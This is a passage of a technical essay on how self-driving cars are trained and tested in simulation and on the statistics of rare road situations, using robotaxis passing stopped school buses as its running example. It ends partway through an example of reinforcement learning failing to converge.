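# Self-driving car crashes and the gap between simulated training data and real roads

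## How self-driving cars are trained and tested, and where simulation comes in

A self-driving car uses a computer system to sense the street, predict what other road users will do, and steer and brake. Some of these cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Engineers fit large statistical models to examples of driving and write few of the driving rules by hand. Because dangerous situations are rare on real roads, they produce many of the examples in simulation, using a computer model of traffic. They also use simulation to check the software before they release it. A simulator contains only what its designers put in or what recordings supplied, so it can lack the situations in which cars later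 crash.

Every state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, extended. On an undivided road, such as a two-lane street, traffic in both directions must stop, according to *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. A stopped school bus is hard for a computer to interpret because it resembles a parked truck, which a car may go around, and its arm resembles an ordinary stop sign, where a car stops and then drives on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses often enough that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026.

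A self-driving car may have learned to wait for a school bus from a rule an engineer wrote, from training data that showed human drivers waiting behind school buses, or from practice in a simulator that included them. In each case, a person had to include school buses or a recording had to capture them.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and brakes but a human must supervise it at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for such cars, defines these systems as hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes watching the surroundings, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing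 the destination. At Level 3, a human must still take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself but works only in certain conditions, while a Level 5 system has no such limits. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

Whether a human is supervising the car affects what an investigator can learn from a crash. With driver assistance, an inattentive human may be as much the cause as a flaw in the software. Supervision can also hide flaws, because the human steps in before they have consequences. Waymo argues that some situations are revealed only by driving without a human, and that both simulation and supervised driving may mask them. The company has an interest in saying this, since it competes with firms that hope to progress from driver assistance to full autonomy, but its point about supervision is sound.

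The "certain conditions" of a Level 4 system are its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which its developer designed it to drive. A domain might cover the surface streets of one city, in rain but not in snow. If it includes those streets at 7:30 on a weekday morning, it includes school buses, even if the developer never listed them. A developer that doubted its cars' handling of school buses could remove school-run hours from the domain.

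### From the camera to the brake

As the car approaches the bus, its cameras pick up the flashing lights and the stop arm. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape and position of the bus, and radar gives the speed of nearby moving objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one model combines these signals over time into a set of objects with their attributes, along with numerical features that have no everyday name. A slower model uses general knowledge from text and images to help with unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The next stage predicts how other road users will behave and generates a trajectory, a planned path with its timing. A separate layer checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car turns it into steering and braking.

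For the school bus, the car should plan to stop well short and wait until the arm folds. It can fail at any stage: it may detect the bus but miss the arm, see the arm but predict that no child will step out, or plan only a brief stop, as it would at a stop sign. The checking layer may not catch the mistake, because a path around the bus can be free of collisions, and the layer can reject that path as illegal only if its rules or training include the law on school buses.

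Machine learning now does most of this work. Older systems divided it among separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that such modules are easier to interpret, but errors accumulate as one passes its output to the next. In end-to-end driving, a single trainable model maps sensor data to driving actions, and training adjusts all of it together. Companies disagree about how far to move toward this design. Waymo has merged many small modules into a few large models but keeps an explicit list of objects and the checking layer. Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. In either design, the "policy" is the learned rule that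 turns what the car perceives into driving actions.

### Learning by imitation and by trial and error

In imitation learning, engineers collect pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a human driver took in it. They then adjust the policy π to minimize the average of L(π(s), a) over all the pairs, where L measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation learning as still the dominant way to train end-to-end models. Nvidia trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 hours of selected driving, which KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) supposes came from more than a million hours.

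A policy can learn from such data to wait for a school bus if the recordings show people waiting, but they may also show people failing to wait. The school district of Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, counts a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Where ordinary driving offers too few good examples, a developer can collect them. Waymo's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* mentions joint data collection with the district on various light patterns and conditions.

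Errors also compound when a policy learns by imitation. Most drivers brake for a bus in good time, so the recordings contain few cars that braked late and stopped beside its front wheels. A policy that brakes slightly late ends up in a position for which it has few examples, so it is likely to err again and drift further from the data. Rowe and colleagues say that more recordings of human driving will not fix this by themselves.

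Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy drives, a scoring rule gives it a reward rₜ at each time step t, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers typically subtract points for collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable driving. Xu and colleagues note that a policy often needs millions of interactions before it settles, and since the early attempts include crashes, nearly all of this practice must happen in a simulator.

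In simulation, a car can learn to wait for a school bus only if the simulator contains stop arms and the scoring rule penalizes driving past them. Gigapixel, a simulator built by Rowe and colleagues, represents vehicles, people and obstacles as boxes, lane lines as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. A copy of the same policy controls every road user, an arrangement known as self-play. After the team adapted the perception part to real camera images, the policies reached competitive scores on standard driving benchmarks without copying human trajectories. So a very simple simulated world can teach a policy a good deal about merging and yielding. But Gigapixel would represent a school bus as another box, so a policy trained there could not learn what an extended stop arm means.

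Many developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues see imitation as a way to start a policy off and reinforcement learning as a way to refine it toward longer-term aims such as safety margins. In dataset aggregation, an intermediate technique, the learner drives in the simulator while an expert policy labels the right action in every state the learner reaches. This supplies the examples of recovery that human recordings lack.

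### Four kinds of simulation

The simplest simulator replays a recording. In the version that *DriveMLP* (2026) uses for training, the policy controls its own car, while other road users follow their recorded paths and the traffic lights change as recorded. Almost everything in the scene is real, so designers need to supply only a model of how the car moves and a way to score its driving. However, the other road users don't react to the car, and Waymo compares this kind of simulation to "stepping into a video replay".

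In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in replay when the automated car leaves its recorded path. They took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving, and gave the car a different but plausible path in each, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The car was in a collision in 83.46% of the scenes. The team had picked scenes in which others would need to react, so the figure doesn't estimate the collision rate for replay in general, but it means that a crash in replay may reflect other road users' inability to react rather than bad driving. The *DriveMLP* team nevertheless chose replay because their scoring rule compares the policy with the human driver's recorded path, and that comparison would lose its meaning if the surrounding traffic behaved differently.

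Hand-built scenarios do not require a recording of the event. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, devised over 50 types of unusual situation, each with one to eight road users who follow written instructions, and placed them in real nuPlan scenes to make over 230 scenarios. The streets and background traffic come from real data, but the designers had to supply the idea for each event, the people in it, their positions and the standard of correct behavior, such as whether the car obeys a police officer who signals it to stop. Building scenarios by hand is the direct way to test how a driving policy responds to a school bus, but it is limited to events that somebody thought of.

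In a simulator with reactive road users, other drivers respond when the car brakes or swerves. This is called closed-loop simulation because the car's actions change what happens next. The reactions may come from a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead, from self-play, or from a model trained on recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 642,640 recorded scenes of nine seconds each. With these models, real data supply the maps, the starting positions and the other drivers' habits, while designers decide which road users to include and what counts as a realistic response. Learned reactions matter most when the car behaves unusually, but they are also least certain then, because the situation differs from the traffic in the recordings.

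Learned world models also generate the sensor data. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and adapted it to produce lidar as well as camera data. Engineers control it with text prompts, driving inputs and scene layouts, and have used it to simulate encounters with a tornado and an elephant, which a fleet could not record in quantity. TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026) describes a similar model from Baidu, used for both training and testing. According to Baidu, it generates up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, about as much as one test vehicle with a safety driver covers in three years (ChinaTechNews.com, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026).

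A distance like that doesn't show which situations the kilometers include. A school bus appears only if someone requests it or the model generates one unprompted. Realistic images aren't enough either. According to Xu and colleagues, world models are limited mainly in how they handle physical rules, causal interaction and motion. A generated bus may look perfect while its lights flash, its arm extends and the children around it move in the wrong order.

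### Simulation for training and simulation for testing

Developers often use the same simulator to train a driving policy and to test it. If the training scenarios include no school buses, the policy may handle them badly, but a test with a school bus in it can reveal the fault while the car is still in development. If the tests include no school buses, developers won't notice any fault in how the policy handles them, and the test results will look better than they should. When training and testing use the same list of scenarios, a situation left off the list is missing from both, so any fault in handling it first shows up on real roads.

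To test driving policies beyond their training data, Gu and colleagues took policies trained only on the standard nuPlan recordings and ran them on the collision-prone part of a set they had built by hand. The best policy scored 0.774 out of 1 for safety, and several scored below 0.5.

Finding a fault in this way starts another round of training, which can introduce new faults. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, calls this the "seesaw problem": engineers train on variations of a failure until it goes away, and later another side of it or an entirely new failure appears. After each change, a developer therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as the test that prompted the change.

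Testing can be more or less independent of training. Waymo uses an automated "Critic" to evaluate its driving software, so that the software does not evaluate itself. But Waymo says the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, so all three could in principle miss a situation that the model represents poorly. Waymo also feeds records from real roads into the process, which partly guards against this.

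### Coverage

Coverage is the degree to which training or test data include the situations the car will meet, weighted by how often they occur and how much harm they can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi in a small town meets only three situations:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Harm if mishandled | Share × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 99.0% | 1 | 0.99 |
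| Pedestrian at a crossing | 0.9% | 50 | 0.45 |
| Stopped school bus | 0.1% | 500 | 0.50 |

A dataset without school buses still includes 99.9% of encounters. But when encounters are weighted by harm, it covers (0.99 + 0.45) ÷ 1.94, or about 74%, of what it should contain.

Real coverage is harder to calculate. A situation is seldom simply present or absent, since a policy that has seen many buses from behind at noon may still fail with an oncoming bus at dusk. The harm figures are a matter of judgment. Xu and colleagues propose a related score for deciding which scenarios to prioritize in training, V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s) + w₃D(s), where R is the danger in scenario *s*, U is the model's uncertainty about it, D is its distance from the existing training data, and the developer sets the weights w. The score helps rank scenarios the developer already has.

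The table also needs a complete list of rows, and nobody has one for a real city. A situation that is dangerous for the system but that its developers have not identified is called an unknown unsafe scenario. Its absence from the table lowers the true coverage but doesn't change the figure the developer calculates. The California DMV's rules list how testing handles such scenarios as one of the topics a manufacturer may cover in its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

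## Statistical theory: why rare situations escape both road miles and simulation

Nobody can list every situation a robotaxi will meet, but developers can use statistics to estimate how much driving it would take to encounter them all. For the most harmful events, that is more than a developer can easily do before releasing a car. Simulation reduces the road driving needed only for events that the simulator can produce.

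### How many miles support a claim about a rare event

Suppose a car has the same chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happens in other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−nF) when F is small. To claim with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below F, a developer needs it to drive so many miles without a fatal crash that a car with rate F would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Solving e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF ≈ 3, so the car must drive about 3/F miles without a fatal crash.

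In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The required distance is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure is a minimum, since it allows for no deaths at all. With one death along the way, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for more demanding claims and for less severe events:

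| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

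The 8.8 billion miles come from the number of deaths a developer would have to observe. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and at the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Detecting that automated cars are safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were 5% safer.

A test fleet can therefore support claims about ordinary crashes but not about deaths. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that 100 cars is an unreasonably small fleet. Ten thousand cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Les quotes in the same discussion, answers that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers. A developer can't use a mass fleet's record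 to justify creating that fleet. Strigini compares this with aviation, where most types of airliner turn out to have low accident rates, but the regulator has to judge a new type before it has a record.

### How the assumptions fail

The miles are not independent, because problems tend to cluster. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that unusual situations may occur together because of the date, the weather, a public event or a particular place. For example, a power outage can leave many robotaxis needing help in the same hour. If each such trigger causes k deaths on average, a death rate of F per mile corresponds to only F/k triggers per mile, and a developer needs 3k/F miles without a death to support the same claim. If deaths came in pairs, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to 550 million.

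The software also changes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, notes that every update, perhaps as often as weekly, may invalidate earlier experience (Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). To drive 275 million miles in one week, at the speed Kalra and Paddock assume, a developer would need about 65,000 cars. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) argues that a developer relying on road tests alone must reset the count to zero after every fix, since any fix may introduce a new fault. This is probably too strict, because most of the old evidence still has some bearing on a slightly altered car. But to count the old miles, the developer needs a separate argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and the seesaw problem that Henry Liu describes is a reason to doubt that it is.

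Miles driven only in dry cities provide little evidence about driving in snow, however many there are. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock give 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994 and 1.09 for 2013, while Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, give 1.26 for 2023. At that rate the minimum falls to 238 million miles, even if the automated car is unchanged. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their own driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

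### Why new types of situation keep appearing

Some rare situations involve an object rarely seen on a road, but many consist of ordinary things in an unusual arrangement. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still have no example of a worker holding a stop sign.

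The number of possible scenes grows very quickly with the number of features used to describe them. If an engineer describes a scene by 15 features, such as the weather, the light and the vehicle ahead, and each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁵ combinations, or more than a billion. Most never occur or need no special response. But the engineer cannot tell in advance which of the rest matter, and a fleet may meet each of them only once in many years.

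Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows how much the variety of surprises matters by comparing two imaginary cars. Both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One car can meet only 100 types of surprise, each about once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its developer has seen each type about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The other car can meet 100,000 types, each about once in 100 billion miles. After the same testing, its developer has seen about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different, and fixed 1% of the types, which raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

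The second car's surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a great many very rare types together make up a large share of the total. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is that dangerous events are rare and depend on a vast number of variables, rather than the shape of the tail. As a result, they argue, most data contain hardly any information about these events. They are right about measuring a crash rate, since 3/F is the same for both of Koopman's cars. But for a developer who hopes to find faults by driving and fix them one by one, the shape of the tail determines whether the method works.

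### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer can estimate how often the fleet will meet new types of situation without knowing what those types will be. Alan Turing devised the method, called the Good-Turing estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The developer sorts the logged observations into types, counts the types that occur exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of observations. If a fleet has logged 10,000 anomalies and 300 types occur only once, the chance that the next anomaly is of a new type is about 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%.

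Suppose a type of situation has probability p. The chance that it is still unseen after n observations is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next observation is of a new type, summed over all types, is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same sum. The developer can therefore estimate the chance of meeting a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by n, without knowing any of the probabilities or how many types exist.

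The estimate is also fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, or a typical error of no more than 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 observations. This assumes independent observations from an unchanging mix of situations, so clusters and new cities make these error figures unreliable too.

The 3% is the chance that any given anomaly will be of a new type. If, for illustration, cars log one anomaly every 1,000 miles, a new type turns up about every 33,000 miles. The estimate doesn't show whether there are a handful of unseen types or many thousands, or whether any of them is dangerous. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts anomalies into types. A developer who treats all school buses as one type will soon have many examples of it. Treating an oncoming bus at dusk as a separate type leaves more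 types in the log that have been seen only once, which raises the estimate.

One sighting of a situation is seldom enough to train or test a car on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to situations for which a system has some data, but less than a chosen minimum. The chance that the next observation belongs to a type seen exactly once so far is roughly twice the number of types seen twice, divided by n. If the same log contains 120 types seen twice, that chance is 240 ÷ 10,000, or 2.4%. Adding the 3% chance that the next anomaly is of a type not yet seen gives a 5.4% chance that the developer has at most one example of it.

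A developer who re-estimates the chance of a new kind of failure every week, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky week. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues devised an upper limit that allows for repeated checks. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the true chance of a new kind of failure never exceeds the limit during testing. They tried it on records of AI agents that write software, with failures sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A developer of automated cars would want a much lower threshold, which would require much more data.

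### When has a developer tested every scenario?

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) approach the same problem through the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get every picture card in a set. Each picture is a type of scenario, such as a lane change or another driver cutting in, and each recorded scenario is a draw.

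The team takes the frequencies of the scenario types already in the recordings and adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability. A computer then draws scenarios at random until it has found every type, counts the draws, and repeats the process many times. For one set of 45 highway scenario types and an undiscovered type with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a 99% chance of finding every type required 46,561 scenarios. When the undiscovered type had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the number rose to 512,982.

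The number of known types made almost no difference. With 15 types instead of 45, the first figure was 45,930. The rarest type dominates because by the time it turns up, the collector has nearly always found the others. Its waiting time follows from the same formula as the mileage calculation. A 99% chance of seeing a type with probability p requires −ln(0.01)/p, or about 4.6/p, draws, which is about 46,000 when p is 1 in 10,000. The coupon collector's problem is therefore subject to the same 3/F rule, applied to discovering a situation instead of bounding a crash rate.

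Hauer and colleagues conclude that a developer with 50,000 recorded scenarios can be 99% sure that no type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more is missing. But they add only one imaginary type at a time. If 100 undiscovered types each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, 46,561 scenarios would leave about one of them unseen on average. With 10,000 types, each with a probability of 1 in a million, the same number of scenarios would include fewer than 5% of them, although together they make up 1% of all scenarios. The Good-Turing estimate is better suited to this case because it estimates the total probability of all unseen types.

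Hauer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The developer has to choose the probability of the undiscovered scenario type, with no obvious way to do so. The recordings must also come from the right places, because more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios of mountain roads.

### Importance sampling and its condition

A computer can simulate scenarios faster than any fleet can drive them, but speed alone isn't enough to avoid these waiting times. If a crash has probability p in each run, estimating p to within a relative error ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs, according to *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). For a probability of 1 in 10 million and an error of 10%, that is about a billion runs, nearly all of them without a crash.

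In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. Each simulated crash x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a crash, where P(x) is its probability on real roads and Q(x) is its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. If a crash occurs in 1 in 10 million real encounters and engineers make it occur in 1 in 10 simulated ones, each simulated crash has a weight of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻¹, or one millionth. A million runs produce about 100,000 crashes, which count as 0.1 of a crash. Dividing by a million runs gives 10⁻⁷, which matches the real rate.

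Engineers don't have to know beforehand which situations are dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues run a batch of simulations, pick the most dangerous ones, shift Q toward situations like them, and repeat. In a highway scenario, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

The method has a condition: every situation in which the car can crash must have some chance of occurring in the simulator. Take two types of crash, again with invented figures. Type A has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per encounter and is in the simulator. Type B has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and is absent, perhaps because the simulator has no stop arms on its school buses. The true probability of a crash is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If type A occurs in a tenth of the runs, the engineers get these results:

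| Simulated runs | Typical estimate | 95% confidence interval | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.94 to 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.994 to 1.006 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9994 to 1.0006 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 × 10⁻⁷ |

More runs narrow the confidence interval but do not move it toward the true value, which is eleven times higher. The interval measures only the uncertainty from the random draws. The engineers cannot tell from the results that type B is missing, because no weight can correct for an event that never occurs in the simulation.

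A simulator that includes type B must also produce it often enough for it to appear in the tests. Suppose it occurs in one simulated run in a billion. The condition now holds, and each such crash would have a weight of 1,000. But a million runs have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one, so the engineers would almost certainly get the same wrong estimate as before. Li, Hays and colleagues, whose method also allows reweighting, therefore require that P/Q stay below a fixed limit and suggest drawing a set share of the tests from the real mix P. For a car, that requires a source of situations independent of the simulator's own list, such as recordings of ordinary traffic.

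The weights also require engineers to know P, the real distribution of traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues say their crash probability is meaningful only if they can estimate P, which they learned from recordings of highway driving. Such estimates are especially likely to be wrong for combinations of conditions. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently, although slippery roads and poor visibility often occur together. Suppose the road is slippery 1% of the time, visibility is poor 1% of the time, and a driver brakes late 1% of the time. If the three are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. If visibility is instead poor during half of all slippery periods, they coincide 50 times as often.

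Liu and Feng report that importance sampling can also become very inefficient when many road users interact over a long period, because the weights can vary very widely. They add that many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

### Can near misses stand in for crashes?

Crashes are rare, but road safety researchers point out that near misses are common and contain information about crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues argue that learning only from crashes discards most of the evidence. They cite SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, which recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes.

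The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 meters behind another and closing at 20 meters per second is 1.5 seconds from a collision. Laughter (2026), in *SevDiff*, found that only 3.5% of the recorded interactions on a busy stretch of expressway in Nanjing came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. But at that rate, finding one takes dozens of observations, while finding a fatal crash takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

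Exposure models also use ordinary events, but they break a crash into steps and estimate each step separately. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, illegally passes 1 in 1,000 of those buses, and finds a child in its path on 1 in 1,000 of those passes. It would then endanger a child once in a billion miles. Directly supporting that figure would take about 3 billion miles without such an event. But 10 million miles would include about 10,000 stopped buses and ten illegal passes, enough for a rough estimate of the first two steps, and cameras on school buses could provide the data for the third. Kodiak, a developer of self-driving trucks, says it uses a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate its collision rates by severity.

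*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fitted a single formula to driving behavior, including its rare extremes, in datasets from several continents. Simulations based on the formula gave crash rates consistent with recorded ones. This is some evidence that ordinary driving data can predict the overall crash rate, but a model can get that rate right even if it overstates one type of crash and leaves out another.

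Researchers often estimate crash rates by fitting a curve to the most severe near misses and extending it beyond the data to the point of collision. Li, Cao and colleagues object that this depends on assumptions about the curve's shape that are hard to verify. Suppose, as a made-up example, that near misses of severity 1 occur in 1 in 1,000 encounters, those of severity 2 occur in 1 in 10,000, and a crash corresponds to severity 6. Two different curves fit these figures exactly. If the frequency falls tenfold with each step in severity, crashes occur in 1 in 100 million encounters. If it follows a power law, they occur in about 1 in 385,000, or 260 times as often.

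Li, Cao and colleagues also find no agreement on what counts as dangerous when the time to collision is between 1 and 2.5 seconds, since many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. They consider such measures reliable for ranking events by severity but not for calculating absolute risk.

If a robotaxi drives past a school bus's extended stop arm when no child is nearby, a detector based on time to collision records nothing unusual, because the car isn't closing on anything. Developers will notice the event only if they have already decided to look for illegal passes, or if somebody complains. Exposure models have a similar limit, because someone must first write down the chain of steps that leads to a crash. The steps may also depend on each other. If the car overlooks stop arms mainly on dark, crowded streets where children are hard to see, a child might be in its path on 1 in 50 illegal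 passes instead of 1 in 1,000, and the danger would be 20 times as great.

Even so, near misses on real roads can reveal a type of event that the simulator lacks, which importance sampling cannot do. If crashes of type B have a probability of 1 in a million per encounter and near misses of the same type are 100 times as common, 30,000 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one near miss, while the same chance of seeing a crash would take 3 million. Near misses are therefore very valuable for discovering what the simulator lacks, provided that the developer defines them broadly enough to catch such events, but they are a weaker basis for estimating how often people will die.

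### How large is the missing share?

No formula gives the share of dangerous situations that a particular fleet hasn't encountered. Koopman's two imaginary cars have the same rate of surprises, and theory alone can't show which one a real robotaxi resembles. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the 2018 slide that introduced the idea.

A developer could tell the two cars apart fairly quickly by sorting a log of surprises by type. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. For the car with 100 possible types, about 37 of those surprises would be of types seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be 37%. For the car with 100,000 types, nearly all 100 would be of different types, and the estimate would be close to 100%. After a billion miles, the estimates would be about 0% and 99%. The developer would have to log the situations and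 not just the failures, because failures should not recur once engineers fix them, and a log of failures would therefore contain few repeats for either car.

Such an estimate would still count every encounter equally, regardless of harm, and a developer cannot weight a situation by its harm if nobody has identified it.

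## Learning theory: how a coverage gap differs from a failure to converge

When a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, the cause may be a coverage gap, where the training data lacked school buses, or a failure to converge, where the training algorithm didn't learn from the ones in the data. The two faults look the same on the road but need different fixes. More training can help an algorithm that hasn't finished learning, but it can't teach a policy about a situation that never comes up in training.

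### Splitting the loss on the road

Both faults raise the policy's loss on the road, which here means the average harm it does per encounter. Let R(π) be the loss of a policy π on real roads and S(π) its loss in the simulator. Training produces a policy π₁. The best policy that the model could represent, as scored in the simulator, is π₀. Then:

R(π₁) = S(π₀) + [S(π₁) − S(π₀)] + [R(π₁) − S(π₁)]

The equation is always true because everything on the right cancels except R(π₁). S(π₀) is the floor, the lowest loss that any policy of this kind can reach in the simulator. S(π₁) − S(π₀) is the shortfall, how far the trained policy's loss in the simulator is above the floor. R(π₁) − S(π₁) is the road gap, the trained policy's loss on the road minus its loss in the simulator.

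Convergence affects only the shortfall. Training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of examples, and it has converged when that average settles near its lowest value. A shortfall can arise because training stops far from that value, which is a failure to converge, or because there are too few examples to represent the simulator's traffic, which is finite-sample error.

The road gap also has two sources. Let P(x) be the share of situation x on real roads, Q(x) its share in the simulator, and r(x) and s(x) the policy's loss in that situation on the road and in the simulator. Then:

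R(π₁) − S(π₁) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] s(x) + Σ P(x) [r(x) − s(x)]

The sum with P − Q measures the coverage gap, since it depends on how much the simulator's mix of situations differs from the road's. The sum with r − s measures the sim-to-real gap, since it compares the policy's loss in the same situation on the road and in the simulator. If the simulator has no school buses, s(x) for a situation with a school bus is the loss the policy would have in the simulator once engineers added one.

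The school bus from the earlier invented table shows how the parts can compare. Stopped buses make up 0.1% of encounters, and mishandling one counts as 500 units of harm. A policy trained without them treats each one as a parked truck and drives past:

| Part of the road loss | Harm per encounter |
|---|---|
| Floor | 0.010 |
| Shortfall | 0.001 |
| Road gap | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.511 |

Perfect convergence would remove the shortfall and lower the total from 0.511 to 0.510. The developer would see a policy within 10% of the best possible simulator score, but that score would not reflect the other 0.5.

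The road gap can also be zero or negative even when a dangerous omission remains, because an excess of difficult pedestrians in the simulator may offset the missing buses. Li, Cao and colleagues similarly criticize validation for usually measuring the total distance simulated rather than which high-risk combinations of conditions it included.

### When training itself fails

Some reinforcement learning algorithms can fail to converge even when they have enough data. Many of these algorithms estimate a value for each state, which is the total future reward expected from that state under the policy. To update a state's value, the algorithm adds the immediate reward to its current estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ, and moves the old value toward the result. This is called bootstrapping because the algorithm uses one estimate to update another.

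van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain how this can go wrong with an example that has only two states. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model has a single weight w and estimates the values as w and 2w. Setting w to zero would make both estimates exactly right.

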